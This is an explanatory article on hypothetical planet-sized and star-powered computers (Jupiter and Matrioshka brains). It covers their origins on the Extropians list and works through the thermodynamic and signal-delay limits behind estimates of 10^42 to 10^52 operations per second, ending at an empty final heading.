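# Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains: estimates of planet-sized and star-powered computation

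## What are Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains?

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer with the mass of a planet, usually pictured as a single compact body. A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and runs on its entire output. It consists of nested shells, or swarms of orbiting machines, and each layer draws its power from the waste heat of the layer inside it. Both are thought experiments, mostly from the 1990s, about how much computing the laws of physics allow, and nobody has drawn up a complete engineering design for either. The figures usually quoted for them range from about 10^42 to 10^52 operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step of computation.

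The word "brain" reflects what the early enthusiasts wanted the machines for, which was running minds as software.

### Where the names come from

Both ideas took shape on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. It is unclear who first proposed the Jupiter brain. In August 1999 a list member asked where the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" came from; he thought he had first seen it used by Perry Metzger, another member. In *Meme trace*, the Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) instead traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of converting Jupiter's mass into computing resources to run versions of himself. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon had been the first author to suggest a planet-sized mind.

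Henson is an American electrical engineer who cofounded the L5 Society, a space-settlement group, in 1975. The Lifeboat Foundation's *H. Keith Henson* gives a practical reason for his wish for copies, which is that one traveller touring the galaxy would find many of the sights burnt out before he arrived, while many parallel selves could visit them all at once. Henson does not claim the Jupiter brain as his own idea. In *Upload/Download*, he describes himself only as a participant on the early list where such concepts "were first discussed". Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, gives the credit "most probably" to Metzger. Both accounts are hedged recollections, and they agree on where the idea was first discussed but not on who proposed it.

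The origin of the Matrioshka brain is clearer. Robert Bradbury (1956–2011), an American computer scientist, developed the idea from a discussion of Jupiter brains in late 1997 and had a long manuscript by July 1999. He named it after the wooden Russian dolls that fit inside one another, having noticed how much a good name had helped the idea of black holes. He announced it to the list that month. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) declared the Jupiter brain "an obsolete concept", mostly for reasons to do with heat.

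### Why computing makes heat

Some of a computer's heat comes from electrical resistance and friction, and better engineering can reduce that part. Destroying information also produces heat, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961 and which no improvement in materials can remove.

NOT and AND gates are two of the simplest components in a computer. A NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so its output reveals its input. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, and, as *Information and Computation are Physical* points out, nobody can tell from the output which pair it was, so the computer has lost that information.

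Physics has not. The basic laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so a distinction that disappears from the computer's memory has to turn up somewhere else, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. That random motion is heat. Erasing one bit lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T this costs an energy of at least

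E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per second. At 30 K, the maximum is ten times higher.

The limit applies only to erasing bits, and a machine can be arranged to erase very little. A reversible AND gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the two original bits through unchanged and records the result on the third line, so the step can run backwards. Intermediate results pile up over a long calculation. To clear them, the machine copies its answer into blank memory and runs the calculation in reverse, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. This is called reversible computing, and ordinary, non-quantum circuits can do it.

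Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, lists two drawbacks of reversible computing: the machine spends time undoing its calculations, and it needs extra circuitry to hold information that an ordinary chip would throw away. More circuitry means a bigger chip and longer signal delays. A reversible device also still wastes some energy on every step. In many designs, this waste falls only in proportion to speed, so running ten times slower wastes about a tenth as much energy per step. The talk *Fundamental Physics of Reversible Computing* counts such relations between speed and dissipation among the field's known results, while calling for physicists to do more work on the open problems. A designer therefore has to run the machine slowly to get the "negligible dissipation" that *Information and Computation are Physical* says the laws of physics permit.

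Even people working on these distinctions could easily confuse them. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brain detail*, first attributed the energy needed to erase information to the Bremermann and Bekenstein bounds, which limit how fast matter can process information and how much information a region can hold. Seven hours later, he corrected himself on the mailing list and credited Landauer.

Whatever heat remains has to leave the machine. On Earth a data centre passes its heat to air or water. In space there is nothing to pass it to. Coolant can carry heat from the inside of a machine to its surface, but from there the heat can leave only as radiation, and a perfectly black surface radiates

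σT^4 watts per square metre

where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K that is about 460 watts per square metre. At 30 K it is less than a twentieth of a watt.

Together, the two formulas imply that halving the temperature halves the energy needed for an erasure but cuts the heat each square metre can radiate by a factor of sixteen, so each square metre supports only an eighth as many erasures. A designer should therefore build cold when energy is the main limit and hot when surface area is. A compact planet-sized computer is limited by surface area, whereas a machine with a whole star's output and room to spread out can run cold.

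### Zeus, a compact design

The best-known design for a Jupiter brain is Sandberg's. An appendix to Sandberg (1999), *The physics of information processing superobjects*, sketches a machine called Zeus. According to the abstract, the paper reviews the physical limits on "density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, included the abstract when he announced the paper to the list in the last days of 1999 (Hanson 1999, *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*).

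Zeus is a sphere 18,000 km across with about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, according to the popular summary *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021). It is made of diamondoid, which is carbon assembled atom by atom into diamond-like structures. It computes with circuits made of quantum dots (specks of material small enough to trap single electrons) and stores data in molecular memory. These parts form a network of fairly independent nodes, each of which computes, stores data or does both. The nodes communicate by light, through optical fibres or across empty space. Sandberg preferred to put the nodes in a layer near the surface, like the cortex of a human brain, with the connections running through the interior.

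A concentric shield around the sphere keeps out radiation and carries the radiators that shed heat. Fusion reactors outside the shield supply power, so Zeus needs no star. The carbon would come from the cores of gas giants or from "star lifting", a hypothetical way of removing material from a star.

The dimensions are consistent, since a solid ball of diamond with a radius of 9,000 km would weigh 1.07 × 10^25 kg, or 1.8 Earth masses. That is less than one percent of Jupiter's mass, so the most detailed Jupiter brain design on record is much closer in mass to Earth than to Jupiter.

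A diamondoid body much more massive than Zeus would give way at its core. The course notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on Sandberg's paper, put the upper limit for such a body at about 10,000 km, where the pressure at the centre matches the energy density of the bonds that hold the material together. For a uniform diamond sphere the size of Zeus, the central pressure would be about 140 gigapascals, against roughly 200 for the bonds. The notes also mention bodies of degenerate matter, the crushed material of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which could in principle hold far more memory, but no one knows how to build a computer out of it.

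### Bradbury's layers

Bradbury's first complaint about the Jupiter brain was that something the size of Jupiter cannot use all the power of a star without melting. The Sun's total output, the solar luminosity, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. According to the radiation formula, a surface as small as Jupiter's would need a temperature of about 18,000 K to radiate that much, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. His second complaint was that a solid body of that size would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior. He also did not think that a crowd of small Jupiter brains around a star would solve the problem, since each would warm its neighbours on every side.

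The first objection doesn't apply to Zeus, which generates its own power instead of absorbing a star's. The second is more serious, though it depends on how much heat the machine produces and how deep inside. Bradbury was judging total capacity when he used the word "obsolete". He allowed that a compact machine might give the quickest answers to a limited set of problems, but thought the Matrioshka brain was better for the largest ones.

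Bradbury's alternative starts from the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most or all of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in *Science* in 1960, and later explained in reply to letters that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not a rigid shell. *The Dyson Sun* puts the surface area of such a swarm, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, at around 600 million times that of the Earth. Bradbury put computers in the swarm and then added more swarms outside it. He credited part of the idea to his training in microbiology, where one organism often lives on what another gives off.

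The innermost layer collects starlight, computes with it and radiates its waste heat outward only. The next layer collects that heat, computes at a lower temperature and also radiates outward. In a steady state, every layer gives off as much power as it takes in, and it runs on the temperature difference between the radiation it absorbs and the heat it emits. The final layer would be close to the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K radiation that fills the universe.

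Colder shells must be much larger. A shell that radiates the whole solar luminosity at 300 K needs a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth-Sun distance, and halving the temperature quadruples the radius. At 77 K, where nitrogen liquefies, the shell lies between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. Bradbury expected any superconducting layers to be colder and farther out than that.

Different layers would use different materials. Bradbury's candidates included titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors. He wanted each layer to orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to keep signal delays short. For the processors he often had in mind rod logic, a design by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for a mechanical computer built from sliding molecular rods. Rod logic is reversible, so it loses energy mainly to friction,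 but Bradbury doubted that it was best at every temperature. Some of the cold outer layers might serve only as long-term storage.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the list, questioned the whole arrangement. He argued that reversible computing releases heat only where bits are erased, so they need not be erased next to the processors. A civilization could compute in a single supercooled sphere and send its unwanted bits to the outskirts or to a black hole. Bradbury found the black hole idea interesting but rejected the cold sphere, because cooling anything below 2.7 K takes a lot of energy, and because even at 50 to 100 K the radiators would be so large that signals would take too long to cross the machine.

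### Taking planets apart

The raw material would have to come from asteroids and planets. For Mercury, Bradbury proposed an exponentially growing array of solar collectors that would beam power to the surface, where mass drivers (electromagnetic catapults) would throw selected material into space. He had apparently estimated that the job would take eleven days. When another mailing list member objected, Bradbury (1999) joked in *Economic Benefit of Manned Space Stations* that he never got to make "any outrageous claims" on the list without somebody challenging them.

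The claim is outrageous because clearing the planet in eleven days would require machinery that could launch some 350 trillion tonnes every second. Energy is less of a problem, since lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

Self-replicating factories, which make copies of themselves until there are enough for the job, would do most of the work. Bradbury (1999), in *Self-replicating factories*, argued that these don't depend on atom-by-atom manufacturing. A 1980 NASA study had described such factories with parts of ordinary size. Their main drawback was how long they took to double in number, which smaller parts would shorten. He calculated that if silicon wafer production kept growing at its then-current rate, there would be enough microprocessors for a Dyson shell within 300 years. Carbon is more plentiful than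 silicon in the solar system, but much of it is locked up in the outer planets and comets. Dismantling Uranus, Neptune and Pluto would take at least 12 years, even with all the available power.

A correspondent named Hal replied that if the 19th-century growth in the use of horses had continued for a few hundred years, it would have produced a Dyson shell made of manure. Bradbury answered that people can only use so much transport, whereas he saw no such limit on their use of computing. That is a fair reason to expect demand to last longer, but it doesn't show that supply could keep pace for three centuries. Bradbury conceded that the silicon would eventually run out.

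He called the manuscript "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation when a reader praised it in December 1999. Later the same day he added that the computers in each node would probably weigh very little compared with the radiators and cooling fluid, and that this part still needed working out.

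## How are the figures from 10^42 to 10^52 operations per second obtained?

Most of these figures come from multiplying the available power, usually the Sun's entire output, by the number of operations that some kind of computer can do with one joule. Astronomers know the solar luminosity to well within one percent, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the choice of computer and what counts as an operation. A few estimates start from an amount of matter instead, and these can be far higher because they leave out the power supply.

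### The Sun running existing hardware

Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) at the University of Leicester calculated in *Matrioshka Brain* that a Matrioshka brain powered by solar panels would have 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. TaihuLight's peak was 1.25 × 10^17 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a pair of numbers) per second, so the Matrioshka brain would perform about 1.1 × 10^36 per second. TaihuLight drew some 15 megawatts, so 9 × 10^18 copies of it would use a little over a third of the Sun's power output.

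AI chips are much more efficient. Nvidia rates its B200, introduced in 2024, at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10^12 per joule. Using the Sun's entire output, such chips would do 1.7 × 10^39 operations per second. Part of the improvement since TaihuLight comes from counting different operations, since the supercomputer's figure is for 64-bit numbers and the chip's is for 8-bit ones, which take far less circuitry. Nvidia also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Newer chips are more efficient, probably by a factor of a few, but memory, networking and cooling would reduce the total.

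### Bradbury's 10^42, and where 10^52 belongs

The most quoted figure comes from replacing the chips with Drexler's rod logic. Drexler's estimates imply that a rod-logic machine drawing 10^5 watts could execute about 10^21 instructions per second, or 10^16 per joule, which is roughly two thousand times what the B200 achieves. Multiplying 10^16 per joule by the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts gives 3.8 × 10^42 instructions per second, or 10^42 in round numbers.

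This is a reconstruction of Bradbury's reasoning, but it has some support. In July 1999 Bradbury told the mailing list that one Matrioshka brain would have between 10^15 and 10^16 times the thought capacity of the entire human population. If the machine does 10^42 operations per second and there are six billion people, each human brain does between about 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 operations per second. That is much higher than the roboticist Hans Moravec's recent estimate of about 10^14, but Bradbury's claim is at least compatible with 10^42.

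The top of the range provides better support for this derivation. Bradbury's table of such machines appears to list 10^52 operations per second alongside a power of 10^36 watts and a galaxy-wide community of Matrioshka brains. Multiplying 10^36 watts by the same 10^16 operations per joule gives 10^52 operations per second. Both powers also appear in Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. It assigns 10^26 watts to a civilization running on one star and 10^36 watts to one running on a galaxy.

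The 10^52 figure assumes the same technology as the 10^42 figure but ten billion times the power, so quoting it for a machine around a single star overstates that machine's speed by a factor of ten billion.

### 10^47 and 10^49, from the Landauer limit

The next two figures do without any particular computer. They divide the Sun's power by the Landauer limit.

Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, came to the question from astrobiology. They wanted to extend the idea of a habitable zone, the range of orbits where a planet could have liquid water, to any place where matter can compute. Their general formula for the greatest possible number of operations per second is

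εP / (α kT ln 2)

where P is the power, ε the fraction of it that can do useful work, and α the number of times over the Landauer limit that a given process costs. For protein-building in living cells they put α at around 10. An ideal computer has an α of 1.

The fraction ε is less than 1 because any engine running on sunlight must release some of the energy as heat. For starlight at 5,800 K and a machine at 290 K, the thermodynamic limit on ε is about 93 percent. Scharf and Witkowski used 90 percent of 3.826 × 10^26 watts at 290 K, which gives 1.2 × 10^47 erasures per second. They describe such structures as entirely hypothetical.

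A colder machine uses less energy for each erasure. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the limiting case. It assumes a Dyson sphere that works as a perfect heat engine, with its computers at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. An erasure then takes about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, which gives a limit of 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second. A machine could approach this limit with an ever larger radiator but never reach it, because a body exactly as cold as its surroundings sheds no net heat.

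The astronomer Jason Wright observed in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that larger spheres compute more efficiently, because they extract more work from the starlight and need less energy for each step, but that the returns diminish steeply. At fixed power, doubling the number of erasures per second requires halving the temperature, which takes sixteen times as much surface area.

Nesting the shells contributes nothing to either figure. Bradbury thought that his layers would raise the usable share of a star's energy from about 30 percent, for a single shell, to 80 or 90 percent. This gain is threefold at most, which is too small to matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate like 10^42, and it disappears at the Landauer limit.

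Two nested shells, the inner one at 600 K and the outer one at 300 K, together erase exactly as many bits per second as the outer shell could alone in direct starlight, if both are perfect heat engines. The inner shell can turn 90 percent of the starlight into work, but erasing a bit there takes twice as much energy as in the outer shell. The outer shell runs on heat from the 600 K surface instead of on starlight, and it can turn only half of that heat into work.

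Wright treated the radiation more carefully in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) and found "little to no advantage" in nesting for computation. He also concluded that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. An example from Scharf and Witkowski may show why. They point out that a tungsten mechanical computer could operate at up to 3,422 °C. A shell just below that temperature would make about thirty to sixty times fewer erasures per second than one at 290 K, but it would need only about 1/26,000 of the surface area, so a builder with little material and plenty of starlight would choose the hot shell.

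### A brighter star

Another way to raise the figure is to use a star other than the Sun. The astronomers Gregory Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues estimated that a dust-cloud computer around one ageing giant star could perform about 3 × 10^50 operations per second. According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), the first part of their work deals with the crisis our civilization would face if computing kept growing exponentially. The cloud far exceeds what would solve that problem, and Centauri Dreams values it mainly as a guide to how other civilizations might behave.

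The figure is plausible as a Landauer estimate. At room temperature, 3 × 10^50 erasures per second need 8.6 × 10^29 watts, or about 2,200 times the Sun's luminosity, and giant stars near the end of their lives often shine several thousand times as brightly as the Sun. The brighter star by itself would therefore account for roughly the whole difference between the cloud's rate and that of Scharf and Witkowski's shell, which is more than three orders of magnitude lower. A star stays that bright for only a small part of its life, so total computing over the long run does not increase in proportion to the rate.

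### Counting components instead of watts

In 1999, Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, estimated the power of a Jupiter brain from the number of computers that would fit inside it. He took from Drexler's work a figure of 10^14 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per cubic centimetre for electronic nanocomputers that don't rely on special quantum effects. He assumed a body 100,000 km across with a tenth of its mass used for computing. This gives 5 × 10^42 MIPS, which he rounded up to 10^43 MIPS, or 10^49 instructions per second.

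Brown's 10^43 MIPS (million instructions per second) is ten million times Bradbury's 10^42 operations per second, though the different units make the two figures look close. Brown's figure is for a body a little smaller than Jupiter.

Such a machine would be difficult to power. At rod-logic efficiency, 10^49 instructions per second take 10^33 watts, the output of 2.6 million Suns. Brown had electronics in mind, which might use less energy. But even if every instruction erased just one bit, at room temperature and at the Landauer limit, the machine would need the output of about 75 Suns. To run on less, it would have to compute almost entirely reversibly. Brown's figure is better read as the number of processors that would fit, multiplied by their top speed, than as a rate at which the whole machine could run.

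Smaller components make the mismatch worse. The course notes *Matrioshka Brains* give diamondoid a storage density of about 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre and molecular devices a fastest switching time of about 10^-15 seconds. If every bit in a solid body the size of Zeus switched at that speed, the total would be 3 × 10^63 switches per second. If each switch erased one bit, again at room temperature, this would take the power of 2 × 10^16 Suns. Both inputs may be sound limits for a single component, but multiplying them doesn't give the speed of a workable computer.

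### Lloyd's quantum bound

The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a more fundamental limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). To carry out a logical operation, a physical system has to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly this can happen, and the restriction depends on energy. A system with average energy E can make at most

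2E / πħ

such changes per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram. By Einstein's E = mc^2 it contains 9 × 10^16 joules, and the formula gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd's bound for a one-kilogram computer is therefore higher than the estimate for the dust cloud around a giant star. But E in Lloyd's formula is the energy the computer contains, whereas the star-powered estimates count the energy it uses up. Lloyd's bound also applies to reversible computers, while the Landauer limit does not.

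To reach the bound, the laptop would have to use all of its energy for computing. In ordinary matter, nearly all of that energy is in the mass of atomic nuclei, where it does no computing. Freeing it would turn the kilogram into radiation, which would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees in the one-litre volume Lloyd gave his laptop. If the radiation escaped freely from the surface, the laptop would give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. The bound for a computer with Jupiter's mass is 10^78 operations per second, and no known way of building a computer comes near it.

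Bradbury had already decided against working from limits of this sort. In August 1999 he told Sandberg that he tried to rely on technologies "that we have or will soon have" (Bradbury 1999, *M-Brain memories*). He said construction could start at once with Pentium chips, which nanocomputers would later replace. He could not picture anyone building a computer that came close to the Bekenstein and Bremermann bounds. The 10^42 figure is therefore more conservative than the others, although it assumes rod-logic computers, which nobody has yet built.

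### The figures side by side

| Operations per second | Machine | Power | What counts as an operation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^36 | Matrioshka brain with 2017 supercomputer hardware | About a third of the Sun's output | 64-bit arithmetic | Eddison and colleagues |
| 1.7 × 10^39 | B200 chips | The Sun | 8-bit arithmetic | Nvidia's rating times the solar luminosity |
| 10^42 | Matrioshka brain with rod logic | The Sun | Instruction | Bradbury, as reconstructed above |
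| 10^47 | Shell at 290 K | The Sun | Bit erasure | Scharf and Witkowski |
| 1.5 × 10^49 | Dyson sphere at 2.7 K | The Sun | Bit erasure | *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* |
| 10^49 | Jupiter brain 100,000 km across | 2.6 million Suns at rod-logic efficiency | Instruction | Brown |
| 3 × 10^50 | Dust cloud around an ageing giant | One giant star | Probably bit erasure | Laughlin, Adams and colleagues |
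| 5.4 × 10^50 | One kilogram at the quantum limit | Not specified; the machine contains 9 × 10^16 joules | Change to a distinguishable state | *Ultimate physical limits to computation* |
| 10^52 | Galaxy-wide community of Matrioshka brains | 10^36 watts | Instruction | Bradbury's table, as reconstructed above |

The fourth column matters most when comparing 10^42 with 10^47, the two figures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used. The second is a hundred thousand times larger, but it is in erasures, while the first is in instructions, which are much bigger units. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers by the schoolbook method starts with 4,096 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, and adding up the results takes several times as many more. If each gate erases about one bit, a single multiplication takes some 20,000 erasures. Scharf and Witkowski's 1.2 × 10^47 erasures per second would then be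 enough for about 6 × 10^42 multiplications per second, which is close to the rod-logic figure.

A reversible machine, by contrast, could perform many logic steps for each bit it erases. If it performed a million, 10^47 erasures per second would accompany 10^53 steps per second. The Landauer limit does not set a maximum for this ratio. The maximum would depend on friction, operating speed and the number of components, which in turn depend on a design that does not exist.

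A later edit to the forum post acknowledges part of this. It says that 1.47 × 10^49 is too low to be the limit, because "the Landauer Limit can be broken", and relabels it a lower bound. However, a reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit without breaking it. The number remains an upper bound on how many bits a machine around the Sun could erase each second. It is not a lower bound on what such a machine would achieve, since a real one could fall short of it by many orders of magnitude, as the B200 calculation does.

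## How do waste heat and signal delay limit such machines?

A machine generates heat throughout its volume but can shed it only from its surface, and its parts can't exchange signals faster than light. Both problems get worse as the machine grows. Sandberg revisited them in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, and reached a discouraging conclusion about planet-sized machines.

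### How large a solid computer can get

Suppose that every cubic metre of a ball of computing material gives off P watts. A ball of radius R then makes (4/3)πR^3 P watts, while a surface at temperature T radiates 4πR^2 σT^4 watts. Setting the two equal gives the largest ball that can cool itself:

R = 3σT^4 / P

The formula assumes that heat travels easily from the interior to the surface. Sandberg set the surface at 3,600 K, above which he expected any molecular material to melt. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which he based on the processors of the time, the ball can have a radius of only 29 cm. At the power density of a human brain, the limit is 2 km. Quantum-dot logic, which Zeus uses, gives off about 62 kilowatts per cubic metre at full speed, so a ball of it can have a radius of 470 metres.

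Running the quantum dots at 3 percent of full speed raises the maximum radius to 470 km. Each step then wastes about a thirtieth as much energy, and each cubic metre performs about a thirtieth as many steps per second, so the heat per cubic metre falls by a factor of about a thousand and the maximum radius grows by the same factor. The larger ball has a billion times the volume, so even at 3 percent speed it performs about 30 million times as many steps per second as the full-speed ball.

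Slower machines can compute more in total because a square metre of surface can radiate only so much heat, and slow steps produce less heat than fast ones. They need more material, however, and a ball of diamond with a 470-km radius would weigh more than Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. If the amount of material were fixed and heat were easy to remove, a builder would still want to run the machine fast.

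These radii depend heavily on the surface temperature. Diamond turns to graphite well below 3,600 K, and most electronics fail at far lower temperatures. At 300 K the surface radiates about 1/20,000 as much heat as at 3,600 K, and the 470-km ball shrinks to 22 metres. Sandberg also estimates that a planet-sized machine at 3 K could erase more than a thousand times as many bits as one at 3,600 K giving off the same heat. But a 3 K machine would need enormous external radiators to give off that much heat, because its own surface would radiate about two trillion times less.

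Pumping coolant through the interior lets a machine use radiators larger than its own surface, as Zeus does with those on its shield. But the pipes take up room, and the outer parts of the machine need enough of them to carry the heat from everything further in. In Sandberg's model, the volume left for computing ends up growing only as the square of the radius. A ball with a radius of one kilometre would have well under one percent of its volume left for quantum dots running at full speed, but 86 percent if they ran at 3 percent of that speed.

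With a surface at 300 K and no extra radiators, Zeus could shed 4.7 × 10^17 watts, about one 800-millionth of the solar luminosity. That is enough for about 5 × 10^33 instructions per second at rod-logic efficiency. Bigger or hotter radiators would allow more, but reaching Bradbury's 10^42 at the same efficiency would require shedding about 200 million times as much heat.

### Crossing times and wiring

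Light takes 2R/c to cross a ball of radius R, where c is the speed of light. For a planet 6,000 km in radius this is 0.04 seconds, so a machine that waits for a signal from its far side before each step can take at most 25 steps per second. If it also has to wait for a reply, the limit is about 12. A one-gigahertz processor that waits for a one-way signal across its full width at each step could be at most 15 cm in radius.

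Sandberg compares the signal delay with the time a single part needs for one step. The two are fairly close in both human brains and microchips. Signals in the brain take up to about 100 milliseconds, and light can cross a ball with a radius of 15,000 km in that time. A single mind spread through a body the size of Zeus could therefore think at roughly human speed. To think a million times faster, it would have to fit inside a radius of 15 metres.

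A large machine can consist of many small units, each synchronised internally, that exchange messages at a slower pace, much as computers on the internet do. Slowing the hardware allows each unit to be larger, but it allows the whole machine to grow even more, so the number of units rises. At 3 percent speed, the quantum-dot ball contains about 30,000 times as many separate units as at full speed. Sandberg expected this to make the machine less unified, but he saw no reason why a society of fast minds could not live in it and act slowly as a group.

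The units also need wiring, which his calculation leaves out. Two randomly chosen points in Zeus are about 9,000 km apart on average. An optical fibre of that length, a thousandth of a millimetre wide and thick, has a volume of about nine cubic centimetres. If it serves a node one millimetre across, the fibre takes up 9,000 times as much room as the node. Real nodes would need many links, some much shorter, but long-distance connections alone can easily make a machine like Zeus more than 99.9 percent wiring. Because the nodes fill so little of the volume, Sandberg could put them in a thin layer near the surface. A layer 3 km thick contains a thousandth of the sphere's volume.

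Using most of the volume for wiring reduces the heat problem, provided the wiring itself produces little heat. If processors fill a thousandth of Zeus's volume, the bare 300 K surface can radiate about 0.15 watts for each cubic metre of processor, which would let the quantum dots run at roughly 1/600 of full speed. Sandberg concluded that any planet-sized computer would either use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage. He thought asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build.

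### Shells around the Sun

A star-powered machine can avoid a hot interior by spreading out, and the same radiation formula gives its size. The table below assumes a complete shell that radiates the whole solar luminosity from its outer surface. An astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth-Sun distance. The last column gives the maximum number of bit erasures that an ideal heat engine could power with starlight at 5,800 K.

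| Temperature | Radius | Time for light to cross | Area compared with the 300 K shell | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 K | 0.017 AU | 17 seconds | 1/10,000 | 6.4 × 10^45 |
| 1,000 K | 0.16 AU | 3 minutes | 1/123 | 3.3 × 10^46 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 2 days | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^48 |

*In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives the same radii for 3,000, 300 and 30 K, and treats 3,000 K as roughly the highest temperature solid material can withstand.

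Going from 300 K to 30 K requires ten thousand times the area and increases signal delay a hundredfold, but yields only about ten times as many erasures. Apart from a small correction for engine efficiency, the number of erasures grows as the fourth root of the area, so doubling the area adds about 19 percent.

Signal delay limits what a machine's operations can be used for, though not how many it can perform per second. A computation in which every part of the 300 K shell needed data from every other part before each step could take only 50 steps a day. Delay would hardly affect billions of separate brain emulations, each housed in a small volume. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, put the typical delay around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes. They suggest that delay may matter more than power in deciding whether such a machine is one mind or a loosely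 connected group of smaller ones. Around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, the workshop's main interest, delays would range from days to years.

Bradbury worried about both signal delays and the weight of the radiators. The table supports both concerns, because signals take a long time to cross cold shells, and these shells need radiators more than anything else. But it also raises the question of why he wanted several layers.

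### What nesting adds

An ideal shell at temperature T, running on radiation from a source at temperature T_h, can erase at most

(L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T_h)

bits per second, where L is the star's luminosity. For a 600 K shell in direct starlight, the second bracket is 1/600 − 1/5,800. For a 300 K shell running on the heat of the first, it is 1/300 − 1/600. When the two are added, the 1/600 cancels, leaving 1/300 − 1/5,800, which is what the outer shell would achieve alone. The inner shell erases 6.0 × 10^46 bits per second and the outer one 6.7 × 10^46, and a single 300 K shell erases 1.3 × 10^47.

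The same cancellation holds for any number of shells. Erasing bits creates entropy in the surroundings, and the amount a machine can create depends only on the temperatures at which energy arrives and finally leaves. Wright used this reasoning in his 2023 paper to show that an inner shell only changes where some of the erasures happen. Since every shell needs its own collectors, radiators and navigation, he concluded that an ideal builder would make only the outer one.

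Wright's own formula has an extra factor of 4/3. Radiation exerts pressure, so the light from a black surface carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a solid at the same temperature. A radiating computer can therefore erase up to a third more bits than the plain Landauer calculation allows, which would raise every entry in the last column of the table by a third. Wright left the factor out of his 2020 review and later corrected the omission. It doesn't affect the argument about nesting, because it multiplies the output of every shell equally.

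Wright also makes a more artificial assumption, that no heat returns from outer shells to inner ones. A real shell radiates from its inner face too, and some of that heat falls on the shells inside it. Wright prevents this by supposing that each shell uses optical circulators, devices that send light arriving from one direction out through a different port, so that radiation passes only outward. He uses them to show that the limit is physically possible and doesn't predict that anyone would build them. For widely spaced shells, the assumption makes little difference. The 300 K shell has four times the radius of the 600 K one, so only a sixteenth of the heat from its inner face would reach the smaller shell, enough to warm it by about 9 degrees.

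Less efficient engines make nesting worse. Wright considers a standard model of an engine running at maximum power, with an efficiency of 1 − √(T/T_h) instead of the ideal 1 − T/T_h. With such engines, shells at 600 K and 300 K together erase 18 percent fewer bits than the 300 K shell would alone, because two shells convert heat into work twice and each conversion is wasteful.

Nesting does help when an operation uses the same amount of energy at every temperature, as in a computer that works so far above the Landauer limit that friction or resistance sets its energy use. Each shell can then do more computing with the waste heat from the previous one. In Wright's example, five ideal shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K extract work at 3.6 times the star's luminosity. This breaks no physical law, because each shell reuses the same energy at a lower temperature.

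Bradbury's rod logic may be a case of this kind. If friction accounts for its energy use and doesn't change much with temperature, the five shells would raise his 3.8 × 10^42 instructions per second to about 1.4 × 10^43. Nesting therefore helps an inefficient computer more than a perfect one, but the gain is still modest. The coldest of the five shells would have a radius of more than 1,500 AU. Stopping at 100 K, with three shells, would still give a total power of 2.2 times the star's luminosity.

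### Small and hot or large and cold?

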